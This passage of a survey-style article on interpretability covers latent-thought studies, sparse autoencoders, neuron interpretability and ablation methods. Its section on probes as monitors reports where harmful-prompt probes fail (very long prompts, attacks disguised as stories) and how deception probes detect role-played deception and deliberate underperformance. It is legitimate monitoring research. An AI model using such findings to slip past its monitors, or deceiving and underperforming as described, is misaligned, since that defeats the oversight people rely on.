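| Coconut | Feeds hidden states back; training gradually replaces written steps with latent thoughts | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
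| CODI | Feeds hidden states back; learns by compressing written reasoning | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |
| Pause-as-thought | Coconut's training schedule, but with learned filler tokens and no feedback | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% |
| Perturbed Coconut | Feeds hidden states back; training mixes in other stages of the schedule 30% of the time | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |
| Written reasoning | Writes out its steps; no latent thoughts | 79.0% | 41.9% |
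| Base GPT-2 | No training on the tasks | 2.4% | 1.4% |

The search-like pattern appears in the probabilities a model gives to nodes at increasing distances from the start of the graph. In Coconut, the probability on nodes that lead to the target rises with each thought, while the spread over candidates narrows. Earlier work interpreted this as breadth-first search, which examines all the nodes at one distance before moving to the next. But the pause-as-thought model shows the same pattern without feeding anything back. In the perturbed Coconut, which does feed its hidden states back, the probability instead starts high and falls with depth. The pattern therefore seems to depend more on the training schedule than on the feedback.

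This control can't rule out search altogether, since Coconut and the pause-as-thought model could both be searching. The removal test better shows whether Coconut needs its thoughts. Without them, its accuracy on the graph task fell by 0.2 points, well within the margin of error.

Aswal and colleagues looked for a scratchpad by applying the logit lens to each thought and counting how often the decoded token matched an intermediate result from a written solution. In CODI, the decoded tokens alternate between intermediate results and other tokens, which had suggested that the model stores numbers for later steps. The pause-as-thought model had more matches overall than CODI, and the two Coconut versions and the written-reasoning model showed a similar alternation to varying degrees. In every model, the match between the order of the thoughts and the order of the written steps dropped sharply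 after the first few steps.

The arithmetic results also show that readable thoughts don't necessarily matter to a model's performance. The pause-as-thought model had more readable thoughts than CODI, but removing them lowered its score by only 5 points, compared with 16 for CODI. The perturbed Coconut did 8 points better without its thoughts. When the researchers repeated the study with a Llama model of about a billion parameters, CODI's alternating pattern disappeared, yet removing its thoughts still lowered its score by 21 points.

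Base GPT-2 scored close to zero on both patterns, so these readouts don't detect search and scratchpads in every model. Attention maps were less discriminating, because base GPT-2 still attended considerably to inserted thought positions, which it had not been trained to use.

A model that performs equally well without its latent thoughts may still be influenced by them when they are present. On the graph task, amplifying certain directions in the thoughts of Coconut and the pause-as-thought model changed the models' answers more often than amplifying random directions did. Aswal and colleagues conclude that the influence of latent thoughts is a matter of degree. However, the effect appeared only at high amplification (the scale went up to 100 times the normal size), so it may be weak evidence about ordinary runs.

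### Probes as monitors

Decodability is the right estimand for someone who only wants to predict something. A company that screens prompts for cyberattacks needs a score that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, whether or not the model uses the same information. Probes also require very little extra compute, since the model computes the activations anyway.

Google DeepMind has put such probes into use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that the best probes classified harmful prompts almost as accurately as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The main difficulty was that probes that worked well on short prompts could fail on very long ones.

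| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| New design, trained without long prompts | 8.6% | 3.0% |

The linear probe failed because it averages scores over the whole prompt. If a harmful request of 100 tokens raises the score by 10 at each token, the average rises by 5 in a prompt of 200 tokens, but by only about 0.001 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. The new design takes the highest average over any short stretch of text, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute the signal. It still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

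Other recent studies find similar drops when the data change. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts using 29 datasets. The AUC was 0.998 on new examples from the same datasets but fell to between 0.81 and 0.92 on datasets left out of training, depending on the type of probe. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe trained on one collection of mathematics problems had an AUC of only 0.630 on another. Expressing the activations relative to a set of reference examples raised the AUC to 0.753.

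More varied training data can make probes much more robust to changes in style. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that deception probes had an AUC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but that it fell sharply when the style of the text changed. Probes trained on several styles had an average AUC of about 0.98, even on styles they had not seen.

Some changes do little harm to probes. *Legible Failures* (2026) studies errors in which a model mixes up which facts in a prompt belong to whom. In all six models tested, a probe trained once detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did after the vocabulary, the irrelevant text or the amount of interference changed. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) finds that probes on fixed prompts are also little affected by changes in batch size and numerical precision. When the model is generating text, however,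 such changes can alter the text and therefore the probe's output.

When a probe fails on new data, the activations may still contain the relevant information. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on a Llama model's activations during role-played deception. Its AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about insider trading, and 0.606 on a test of deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on each test's data, using only 100 principal components from the role-play activations, scored between 0.869 and 0.950. The original probe relied on directions that happened to correlate with deception in the role-plays, much as the regression slope in the toy network depended on the correlation between the inputs.

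Top-activating examples helped find better directions. For each of the 100 components, Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how well it would generalise. A new probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components raised the AUC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading test, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on underperformance. They did not ablate the chosen components, so it is still unknown whether the Llama model uses them when it deceives.

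## Can activation data show which units to assign roles to?

The components given candidate roles so far are neurons, attention heads, principal components and autoencoder directions. Researchers can record and change all of these, so each is a legitimate choice of unit. But they divide up the same activations in different ways, and what a component seems to do depends on the division.

Let A and B in the toy network be real numbers again, with Y = A + B. Raising either component by 1 raises Y by 1, so both affect Y. Now describe the same activations by their sum S = A + B and their difference D = A − B. This description loses no information, because A = (S + D)/2 and B = (S − D)/2. Raising S by 1 with D fixed raises Y by 1, but changing D with S fixed does not change Y. The same network therefore has two components that affect Y in the first description and only one in the second.

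The effect of a single unit can depend on which other units are chosen with it. Suppose Y = A. If the units are S and D, raising S by 1 while holding D fixed raises Y by ½. If the units are S and B, raising S by 1 while holding B fixed raises Y by 1. Both are real interventions on the same network, so do(S = s) is incomplete without specifying what stays fixed.

Few current tools use neurons as their units. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists the usual alternatives: learned features such as those of sparse autoencoders, directions in the residual stream, and separate models that describe activations in words.

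Yet the architecture does give neurons a special status. In a transformer, "neuron" usually means a unit in an MLP layer, which processes each position in the text separately. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input. Rotating the inputs before applying this function generally gives a different result from rotating the outputs afterwards, so the neurons' axes affect what the network computes. The residual stream has no such special axes, because someone could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that writes to it, and undo the rotation in every matrix that reads from it without changing the network's outputs, provided the normalisation steps are handled carefully. This argument is based on the architecture rather than activation data, and it leaves open whether a person can describe what each neuron does.

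### Remixing the hidden variables

An autoencoder looks for units in the recordings themselves. Its encoder f turns an activation vector x into hidden variables z = f(x), and its decoder g turns z back into an approximation of x. Training makes the average reconstruction error

E‖x − g(f(x))‖²

as small as possible. It is tempting to treat the hidden variables of a well-fitted autoencoder as the network's real units.

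But take any invertible function M and use it to remix them. The new encoder computes z′ = M(f(x)), and the new decoder undoes the remixing before it decodes, so g′(z′) = g(M⁻¹(z′)). The reconstruction is then

g′(f′(x)) = g(M⁻¹(M(f(x)))) = g(f(x))

which is the same as before on every input. The error is also the same, however many runs someone records. For example, M could replace a variable for French and a variable for legal text with their sum and difference. The reconstruction error gives no reason to choose one pair over the other.

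Requiring the hidden variables to be statistically independent isn't enough either. Suppose two activations x₁ and x₂ vary continuously. Let u₁ be the share of runs in which the first activation is at most x₁, and let u₂ be the share in which the second is at most x₂, counting only runs with the same value of x₁. Then u₁ and u₂ are independent, each is uniform between 0 and 1, and together they determine x₁ and x₂. Starting with x₂ instead generally gives a different independent pair. If x₁ is a mixture of French and legal text, so is u₁, because u₁ is x₁ on a new scale.

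Joshi and colleagues cite general theorems by Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and Locatello and colleagues (2019) showing that no method can recover the variables behind unlabelled data without additional structure.

### What sparsity adds

Sparse autoencoders get their additional structure from a penalty on activity. In the standard version,

zᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ) and x̂ = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + c

where x̂ is the reconstruction and each learned direction dᵢ has length 1. Training minimises the average of

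‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The number λ sets how much reconstruction error to accept in exchange for less activity. Without the rule about the length of each dᵢ, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every zᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ. Some versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active directions.

A penalty on total activity can distinguish between remixed solutions that reconstruct the activations equally well. Suppose a pair of activations is (1, 0) on French text and (0, 1) on computer code, and no text is both. With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each input needs one coefficient of 1, so the total activity is 1. Two directions at 45 degrees to these also allow perfect reconstruction, but each input then needs two coefficients of size 0.71. Their total is 1.41 (ignoring signs), so the penalty favors the original directions.

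Sparsity can also select the wrong units. Suppose four directions at right angles stand for English, French, law and cooking, and each text's activation is the sum of its language direction and its subject direction. An autoencoder that learns these four directions needs two per text, with coefficients that add up to 2. Another autoencoder could learn four directions for the combinations, such as French law and English cooking, and would need only one per text, with a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly with the same number of directions, but the combinations are sparser. If the next layer uses language separately from subject, sparsity has selected units that the next layer does not use. The autoencoder can't reveal this because, like a probe on input properties, it is trained without information about later layers.

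The choice of dictionary size causes a related problem. Lin and Liu describe 2025 experiments by Leask and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. They inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and found that about a third of the larger one's features were absent from the smaller one. Features of larger autoencoders could also decompose into combinations of smaller autoencoders' features.

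Lin and Liu go too far in concluding that, without a canonical set of features, the decomposition is arbitrary up to rotation and attributing causal behaviour to individual features is unjustified. A smaller dictionary has less room, so it could miss a third of the features even if every feature it contains is right. Sparsity also rules out many rotations, as the French and code example shows. And the effect of a specified intervention on a feature is a fact about the network, whether or not another autoencoder would have found that feature. The decomposition of single units into several is harder to dismiss. If "French law" is one unit in a large dictionary and two units in a small one, someone has to choose which size to use, and the recordings don't determine that choice.

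Even a feature with a clear description may not be a unit that training created. Researchers often score a description by how well it predicts when the feature is active on new text. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that such scores can be high even for features of transformers with random weights. As with the randomised BERT, the activations still carry information about the words, and a feature that responds to "Tuesday" is easy to describe. Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but an average score over all features may not show how many.

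### When theorems do recover the variables

Causal representation learning is the study of what further information would be enough. In its usual set-up, as Joshi and colleagues describe it, interpretable variables c, such as the language and sentiment of a text, produce the recorded data x through an unknown function, x = g(c). The aim is to find conditions under which every solution that fits the data recovers c up to order and scale. The data then separate the variables from one another but don't determine their order or units.

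Differences between contexts can provide this information. Suppose c₁ and c₂ are uncorrelated, and the activations are x₁ = c₁ + c₂ and x₂ = c₁ − c₂. In one collection of texts both variables have variance 1, and in another c₁ has variance 4. The covariances of the activations are

| Collection | Var(x₁) | Var(x₂) | Cov(x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The first row looks the same however one rotates the axes, so we can't identify c₁ or c₂ from it alone. We can identify them by comparing the two collections. The variance grows by a factor of 4 along the direction (1, 1) and doesn't grow along (1, −1), and these are the directions in which c₁ and c₂ enter the activations. In general, if x = Gc and the two covariance matrices are Σ₁ and Σ₂, the columns of G are the eigenvectors of Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹, provided that each variable's variance changes by a different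 factor.

Researchers can easily run a language model on different collections of text without changing the network. The other assumptions are less plausible. Concepts are usually correlated. For example, in almost any collection, French text mentions Paris more often than English text does. The calculation also needs G to be invertible, which rules out having more variables than activations. Many researchers think language models violate this condition. The superposition hypothesis, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines it, is that models approximately represent more features than their activation space has dimensions.

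Other theorems use pairs of observations from before and after an intervention. In this literature, an intervention changes one of the variables behind the data, such as the sentiment of a prompt, and leaves the network unchanged. Activations recorded before and after a researcher edits a prompt are therefore still observational data, and these theorems are about how much such data can show when the researcher chooses the inputs well.

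According to *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions* (Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh, 2025), Brehmer and colleagues showed in 2022 that such pairs can identify the hidden causal model, even if the interventions are random and unknown. That result requires interventions on every hidden variable individually. Li and colleagues instead allow interventions on groups of variables and calculate how much of the model can still be identified. The identifiable part is an abstraction, a model that describes the system in less detail.

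A linear example illustrates why the model becomes coarser. Let the activations be x = c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + c₃g₃, where the three directions are fixed and the variables don't affect one another. If c₁ and c₂ always change together, in varying proportions, the differences between paired activations span the plane containing g₁ and g₂. Any two distinct directions in that plane explain the differences equally well, so we can identify the pair only as a block. Overlapping groups can sometimes separate the variables further. If other edits change c₂ and c₃ together, their plane meets the first along g₂, which identifies that direction even though c₂ never changed alone.

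Changing one variable at a time is realistic for a few concepts in language. Replacing "dog" with "dogs" changes the grammatical number and very little else. But someone who rewrites a cheerful review as an angry one will probably also change its vocabulary and length. Li and colleagues' assumption is therefore much closer to what can be done with prompts, though a result like theirs may identify sentiment, vocabulary and length only as a group, without separating them.

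Sparse shift autoencoders, which Joshi and others introduced in 2025, were designed for activations of language models. They learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts, using the difference between the two activation vectors. If h = Gc, this difference is

h′ − h = G(c′ − c)

so any concept that stays the same drops out. According to Joshi and colleagues, the concepts that vary are identifiable up to order and scale if the changes are diverse enough.

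In the earlier example with languages and subjects, which directions are sparsest depends on how often both change in the same pair. Let the shift from English to French and the shift from law to cooking have length 1 and be at right angles, and let p be the share of pairs in which both change. With one direction for language and one for subject, a single change needs total activity of 1 and a double change needs 2, for an average of 1 + p. With two directions that each combine language and subject, every pair needs about 1.41. The separate directions are therefore sparser if p is below about 0.41, and the combinations are sparser above that. Joshi and colleagues warn that when two concepts, such as sentiment and topic, always change together (p = 1), the method doesn't recover them separately.

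Researchers can partly control whether language models meet the conditions. They can write pairs in which each concept often changes alone, while pairs from ordinary text will often change many things at once. The linear equation is harder to guarantee, although many concepts seem to correspond roughly to directions.

Even if all the conditions hold, these theorems recover only the variables behind the text. A network can encode such a variable without using it, as BERT seemed to do with phrase boundaries when its input included the words it was predicting.

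### Do neurons have one job each?

Researchers turned to learned units largely because neurons looked hard to interpret. Many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In a 2023 project at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that these explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons (1.7%).

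Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the AI company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gives estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audits count neuron poles, and each neuron has two, one for positive activation and one for negative. About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

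The essay's best-known example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years, researchers cited it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and round shapes move its activation in the opposite direction.

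Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to related features during training. One language neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Bad tools can also make a neuron look mixed. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool covered only earlier text, which left out the next word, "boat".

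Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Retraining with an improved architecture, but the same model size and training data, raised the share to 99–100%. This suggests that poor learning in deep layers caused much of the difficulty in interpreting that model's neurons, although it doesn't show that the same is true of language models.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, Nanda objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and thinks several of its examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata concedes part of this point. The percentages depend on the treatment of weak activations and on what counts as one thing, and Cammarata warns against relying on a single score.

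The definition certainly affects the comparison with 2023. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. The 2023 figure for the same model was 1.7%. Sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, so it can't explain the difference, but the 2023 figure used a criterion based on variance in activation, while the new one counts neurons that have a main meaning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about comparing 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen3-32B.

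Researchers can test a description of a neuron by writing it from some of the neuron's activations and checking whether it predicts the others, or predicts what happens when someone changes the neuron. This is a better test than asking whether "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one role, which more recordings won't settle.

### How much of the neuron evidence is observational?

The 90% figure describes what activates a neuron, so it is observational evidence for the first of the three claims about a role. It doesn't establish what the neurons do to the output. Some of Cammarata's other evidence comes from the weights. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to be a way of storing the feature for later layers to read, but Cammarata now says that nothing reads that combination.

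*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion from Goodfire, adds interventions on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. The researchers also traced how each neuron interacts with others and grouped its uses into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for most of their causal effect, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

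Tigges and colleagues then tested descriptions written by AI agents. Given a description, a model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the network after ablating the neuron repaired 73% of the damage that such a repair could fix at best. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture much of what matters about the strong activations.

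A neuron can also seem to have a different number of roles when judged by its outputs instead of its inputs. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that adds the token "John" both on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it has one role if judged by what it adds. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers, and found that they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong.

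Larger models can need a smaller share of their neurons per token but many more neurons in total. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, pseudonymous, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A person can't follow 286,000 neurons for each token, even if each neuron has a clear description.

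In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai also found a selection effect. Expert neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens that the model routed to them. They looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, so sorting the tokens produced much of the apparent selectivity. It is still unknown whether this also happens in Goodfire's model.

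The choice of text matters for all these findings. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests repeating the tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron could have one role on ordinary documents and another on these inputs. Nanda has also raised a concern about combinations of neurons. Hindustan Times illustrates it with a neuron for pointed objects that could contribute to a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

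To show that neurons are the right units, researchers have to show that neurons do better than the alternatives on the same tests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. Equal sparsity doesn't make neurons the better units, but it removes one of the main reasons for training a sparse autoencoder, which always introduces some reconstruction error.

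### Is the choice of units subjective?

Causal inference begins after someone has chosen the variables, so arguably the choice is partly subjective and no causal method can validate it. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán has made the related point that whether obesity shortens life depends on how one would change it, since diet and surgery have different effects of their own. The direction S raises the same problem, because its effect is ½ or 1 depending on what stays fixed.

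On this view, learning the units from data still requires judgement. Someone chooses the training texts, the size of the dictionary and the penalty λ, then usually checks whether the features look right on examples that people already understand. Causal representation learning also depends on assumptions that someone has to choose.

Joshi and colleagues offer the basis for a reply by treating identifiability as a claim about what an investigator can recover through particular interactions with a system, not about which entities really exist. In their example, an investigator can't tell a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one by looking at them or weighing them, but can with a magnet. The investigator chooses which interactions to try but doesn't control how the filings respond.

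Likewise, a researcher can describe the toy network by A and B or by S and D, but once they have fixed the units and the intervention, the effect is the same for everyone who measures it. The two descriptions also agree about every possible intervention, because each translates exactly into the other. A subjective choice of units therefore doesn't make claims about effects subjective. It is a bigger problem for claims about algorithms, because a network might appear to carry out different steps when described in different units.

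Recordings of activations can also show that some choices of units are worse than others. For example, a set might need thousands of units to explain one behaviour, or the descriptions of its units might fail on new text. But if two candidate units always vary together in the recordings, an investigator can't tell from the recordings alone which one to assign the role to.

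## What does intervening on a component establish?

Researchers can change the activation of a chosen unit, such as a neuron or a direction, and rerun the network. This avoids confounding because the researcher, not the input, sets the new value. If the output changes, the change to the unit caused it. What researchers can conclude about the unit's role depends on the value they insert, the run they insert it into, and which other components can respond.

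### What to insert

Ablation removes the information a component carries by replacing its activation with another value. The common methods insert different values, so they estimate different quantities. Let A(x) be the component's usual activation on input x, and let Y(x, a) be the network's output on x with A set to a. In the table's example, A is 1 on half of the inputs and 3 on the other half, and Y = (A − 2)², so the unmodified network always outputs 1.

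| Ablation | Value inserted | Average output afterwards | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | E[Y(X, 0)] | 4 |
| Mean | The average activation, Ā | E[Y(X, Ā)] | 0 |
| Resample | The activation on another random input, X′ | E[Y(X, A(X′))] | 1 |
| Optimal | The constant a* that disturbs the output least | E[Y(X, a*)] | 1 |

Ablating A therefore raises the output by 3, lowers it by 1 or leaves it unchanged, and all three results are correct. This component never takes the value zero or its mean value (here 2). Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, mentions a similar case in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their mean is at the centre, where no activations occur.

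Zero ablation also removes whatever is constant across the inputs. If A is 1 on every input and Y = A × B, zero-ablating A sets Y to 0, while the other three methods leave Y unchanged. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give an example from indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Every prompt calls for a name, so zero ablation can destroy the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation leaves that mechanism in place and tests only how the model chooses between names.

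Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or put later layers into a state that never came up in training. Zero, mean and resample ablation all delete everything A says about the input, so any difference in damage between them must come from spoofing. Optimal ablation keeps spoofing to a minimum by searching for the constant

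a* = argmin over a of E[L(Y(X, a), Y(X))]

where L measures how far the altered output is from the original one. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement does the average damage of the constants it draws, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member.

For the median component on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. Most of the damage from zero ablation of a typical component therefore came from the zero itself, not from the missing information. Optimal ablation is still not a neutral standard, because its constant is fitted to the task and so it does not measure a contribution that is the same on every prompt.

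### Patching in two directions

Activation patching takes the replacement from a particular second input. Mueller's example pairs the prompt "The manager", which calls for "is", with "The managers", which calls for "are". One can run the first prompt and insert an activation from the second, which corrupts the run, or run the second and insert an activation from the first, which restores part of the original computation. (Researchers also call these noising and denoising.)

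The two directions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. Suppose A and B are both 1 on the original prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one.

| Rule | Corrupting A in the original run | Restoring A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Y = A AND B | Output falls from 1 to 0 | Output stays at 0 |
| Y = A OR B | Output stays at 1 | Output rises from 0 to 1 |

Corrupting A shows whether its original value is necessary when everything else is as it was in the original run, while restoring A shows whether that value is sufficient when everything else comes from the corrupted run. Joshi and colleagues observe that researchers often call components "the" mechanism after showing that changing them is enough to change a behaviour, though that label also implies that the behaviour needs them and has no other source.

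The same choice arises for a circuit, a part of the network that supposedly carries out a task. Miller and colleagues list four tests.

| Prompt | What the researcher changes | Expected result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Corrupts the circuit | The model fails |
| Corrupted | Restores the circuit | The model succeeds |
| Original | Corrupts everything else | The model still succeeds |
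| Corrupted | Restores everything else | The model still fails |

The second and third tests both check whether the circuit is sufficient, but the third is stricter. When a researcher restores the circuit's activations in a corrupted run, the restored information can also reach the output through components outside the circuit. The third test prevents this by corrupting every connection outside the circuit.

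### Total, direct and indirect effects

A component can affect the output straight away or by changing other components. To separate these effects, let a cause change from c to c′, and let M be a component that lies between the cause and the output. M(c) is the value M takes when the cause is c, and Y(c, m) is the output when the cause is c and M is set to m. Then

Total effect = Y(c′, M(c′)) − Y(c, M(c))

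Direct effect = Y(c′, M(c)) − Y(c, M(c))

Indirect effect = Y(c, M(c′)) − Y(c, M(c))

The direct effect is the change in the output when the cause changes but M keeps its old value. The indirect effect is the change in the output when the cause stays the same but M takes the value it would have had if the cause had changed. When the cause is the prompt and M is a component, a corrupting patch measures the indirect effect, and Mueller uses the term in this sense. But a component can also be the cause, with later layers as M, so "the direct effect of head 5" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies both the cause and M.

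The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect only if the intermediate component M doesn't interact with the other pathways, so they can't always be read as shares of the total. For example, let the input X change from 0 to 1, with components A and B both copying X and A serving as M.

| Rule | Total effect | Direct effect (through B) | Indirect effect (through A) |
|---|---|---|---|
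| Y = A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y = A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y = A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under AND neither pathway gets any credit, and under OR both get all of it.

Path patching measures effects like these inside a network by sending the altered activation only along chosen connections. In the earlier example where A's two effects cancel (Y = A + C + B, with C = −A), path patching can measure each effect separately. Miller and colleagues note that one can also isolate every complete path from input to output, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

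Opposing pathways also explain why A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of it, and ducking saves the hiker's life. The boulder doesn't explain the survival, since the hiker would also have lived if there had been no boulder. A method that keeps only components that affect the final output can miss components that affect an intermediate step, as the boulder does.

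An earlier study traced how Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. One of the main features in that study, which promotes the next item in a sequence, seemed to have no causes of its own. Mueller repeated the analysis with that feature's activation as the outcome, instead of the model's answer, and found a chain of features for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences. Including such local causes makes the graph larger, and this one also contained features for a citation format that happened to be common in the data.

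### When either pathway is enough

Overdetermination is the hardest case for ablation. Let A and B both copy a bit X, with Y = A OR B.

| Intervention | Y when X = 1 | Y when X = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| do(A = 0) | 1 | 0 |
| do(B = 0) | 1 | 0 |
| do(A = 0, B = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| do(A = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| do(B = 1) | 1 | 1 |

Zeroing either component alone changes nothing on any input, so a search that ablates one component at a time would discard both. Zeroing them together destroys the behaviour. Forcing either one to 1 when X is 0 also reveals its effect. Mueller therefore recommends that researchers activate components when they are inactive, as well as ablate them when they are active. If X is equally likely to be 0 or 1, resample ablation of A alone also shows an effect, because it sometimes inserts a 1 when X is 0 and so raises the average output from ½ to ¾.

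*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this network to show what happens when researchers judge circuits only by whether they reproduce normal behaviour. A circuit that keeps A and zeroes B gets a perfect score, and so does one that keeps B and zeroes A, and one that keeps both. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out only the one that keeps both, which is the complete circuit. A further preference that treats A and B alike can't choose between the other two, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged. If the tests also include do(A = 1) and do(B = 1), only the complete circuit gets a perfect score. For example, when X is 0, the circuit with only B predicts an output of 0 under do(A = 1), but the true output is 1.

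In a large network, nobody knows in advance which components to test together. It is unclear how often this matters. Redundancy is common, since researchers can prune many components with little loss. But Mueller points out that redundant components usually add to each other's effects, so ablation can detect the small difference each one makes. As of 2024, Mueller knew of no group of components in a large language model that was overdetermined in the strict sense of the OR network.

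Researchers have found backup components, which take over only when another component fails. Suppose A copies a binary input X, B = X AND NOT A, and the output is Y = A OR B. B is 0 in every unmodified run, so it looks inactive in recordings. Zeroing A when X is 1 switches B on, and the output stays at 1. The total effect of A on Y is therefore zero, although its direct effect, with B held at 0, is 1.

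*The Hydra Effect* reports this kind of compensation in language models recalling facts. When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, another layer made up for part of what was lost. This is surprising because the models were trained without dropout, which would have given them an obvious reason to learn backups. The study also found that late MLP layers suppress the model's most likely token. If they suppress it less when earlier layers promote it less, this would also soften the effect of an ablation. Most layers were only loosely connected, and ablating one affected only a few later layers.

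Later work found that compensation is widespread but unreliable. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text. Models from several families partly compensated for the ablation, but the amount varied widely between prompts. Rushing and Nanda trace some of this compensation to the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its overall size.

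Suppose two components write 3 and 4 in perpendicular directions, so the residual stream has length 5, and the answer's score is their sum divided by that length, (3 + 4)/5 = 1.4. If the length stayed at 5, removing the first component would lower the score by 3/5 = 0.6. But the length falls to 4, so the new score is 4/4 = 1, a loss of only 0.4. The loss is a third smaller even though the second component's output did not change, so compensation is not always evidence of a dedicated backup.

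### Activations that no input produces

Adjustment failed on recordings because A hardly ever varies while the other activations stay fixed. An intervention creates these missing combinations, so it can measure effects that can't be estimated from recordings. But this also means that later layers may receive a combination that no input produces, and their response to it may be weak evidence of how the network normally operates.

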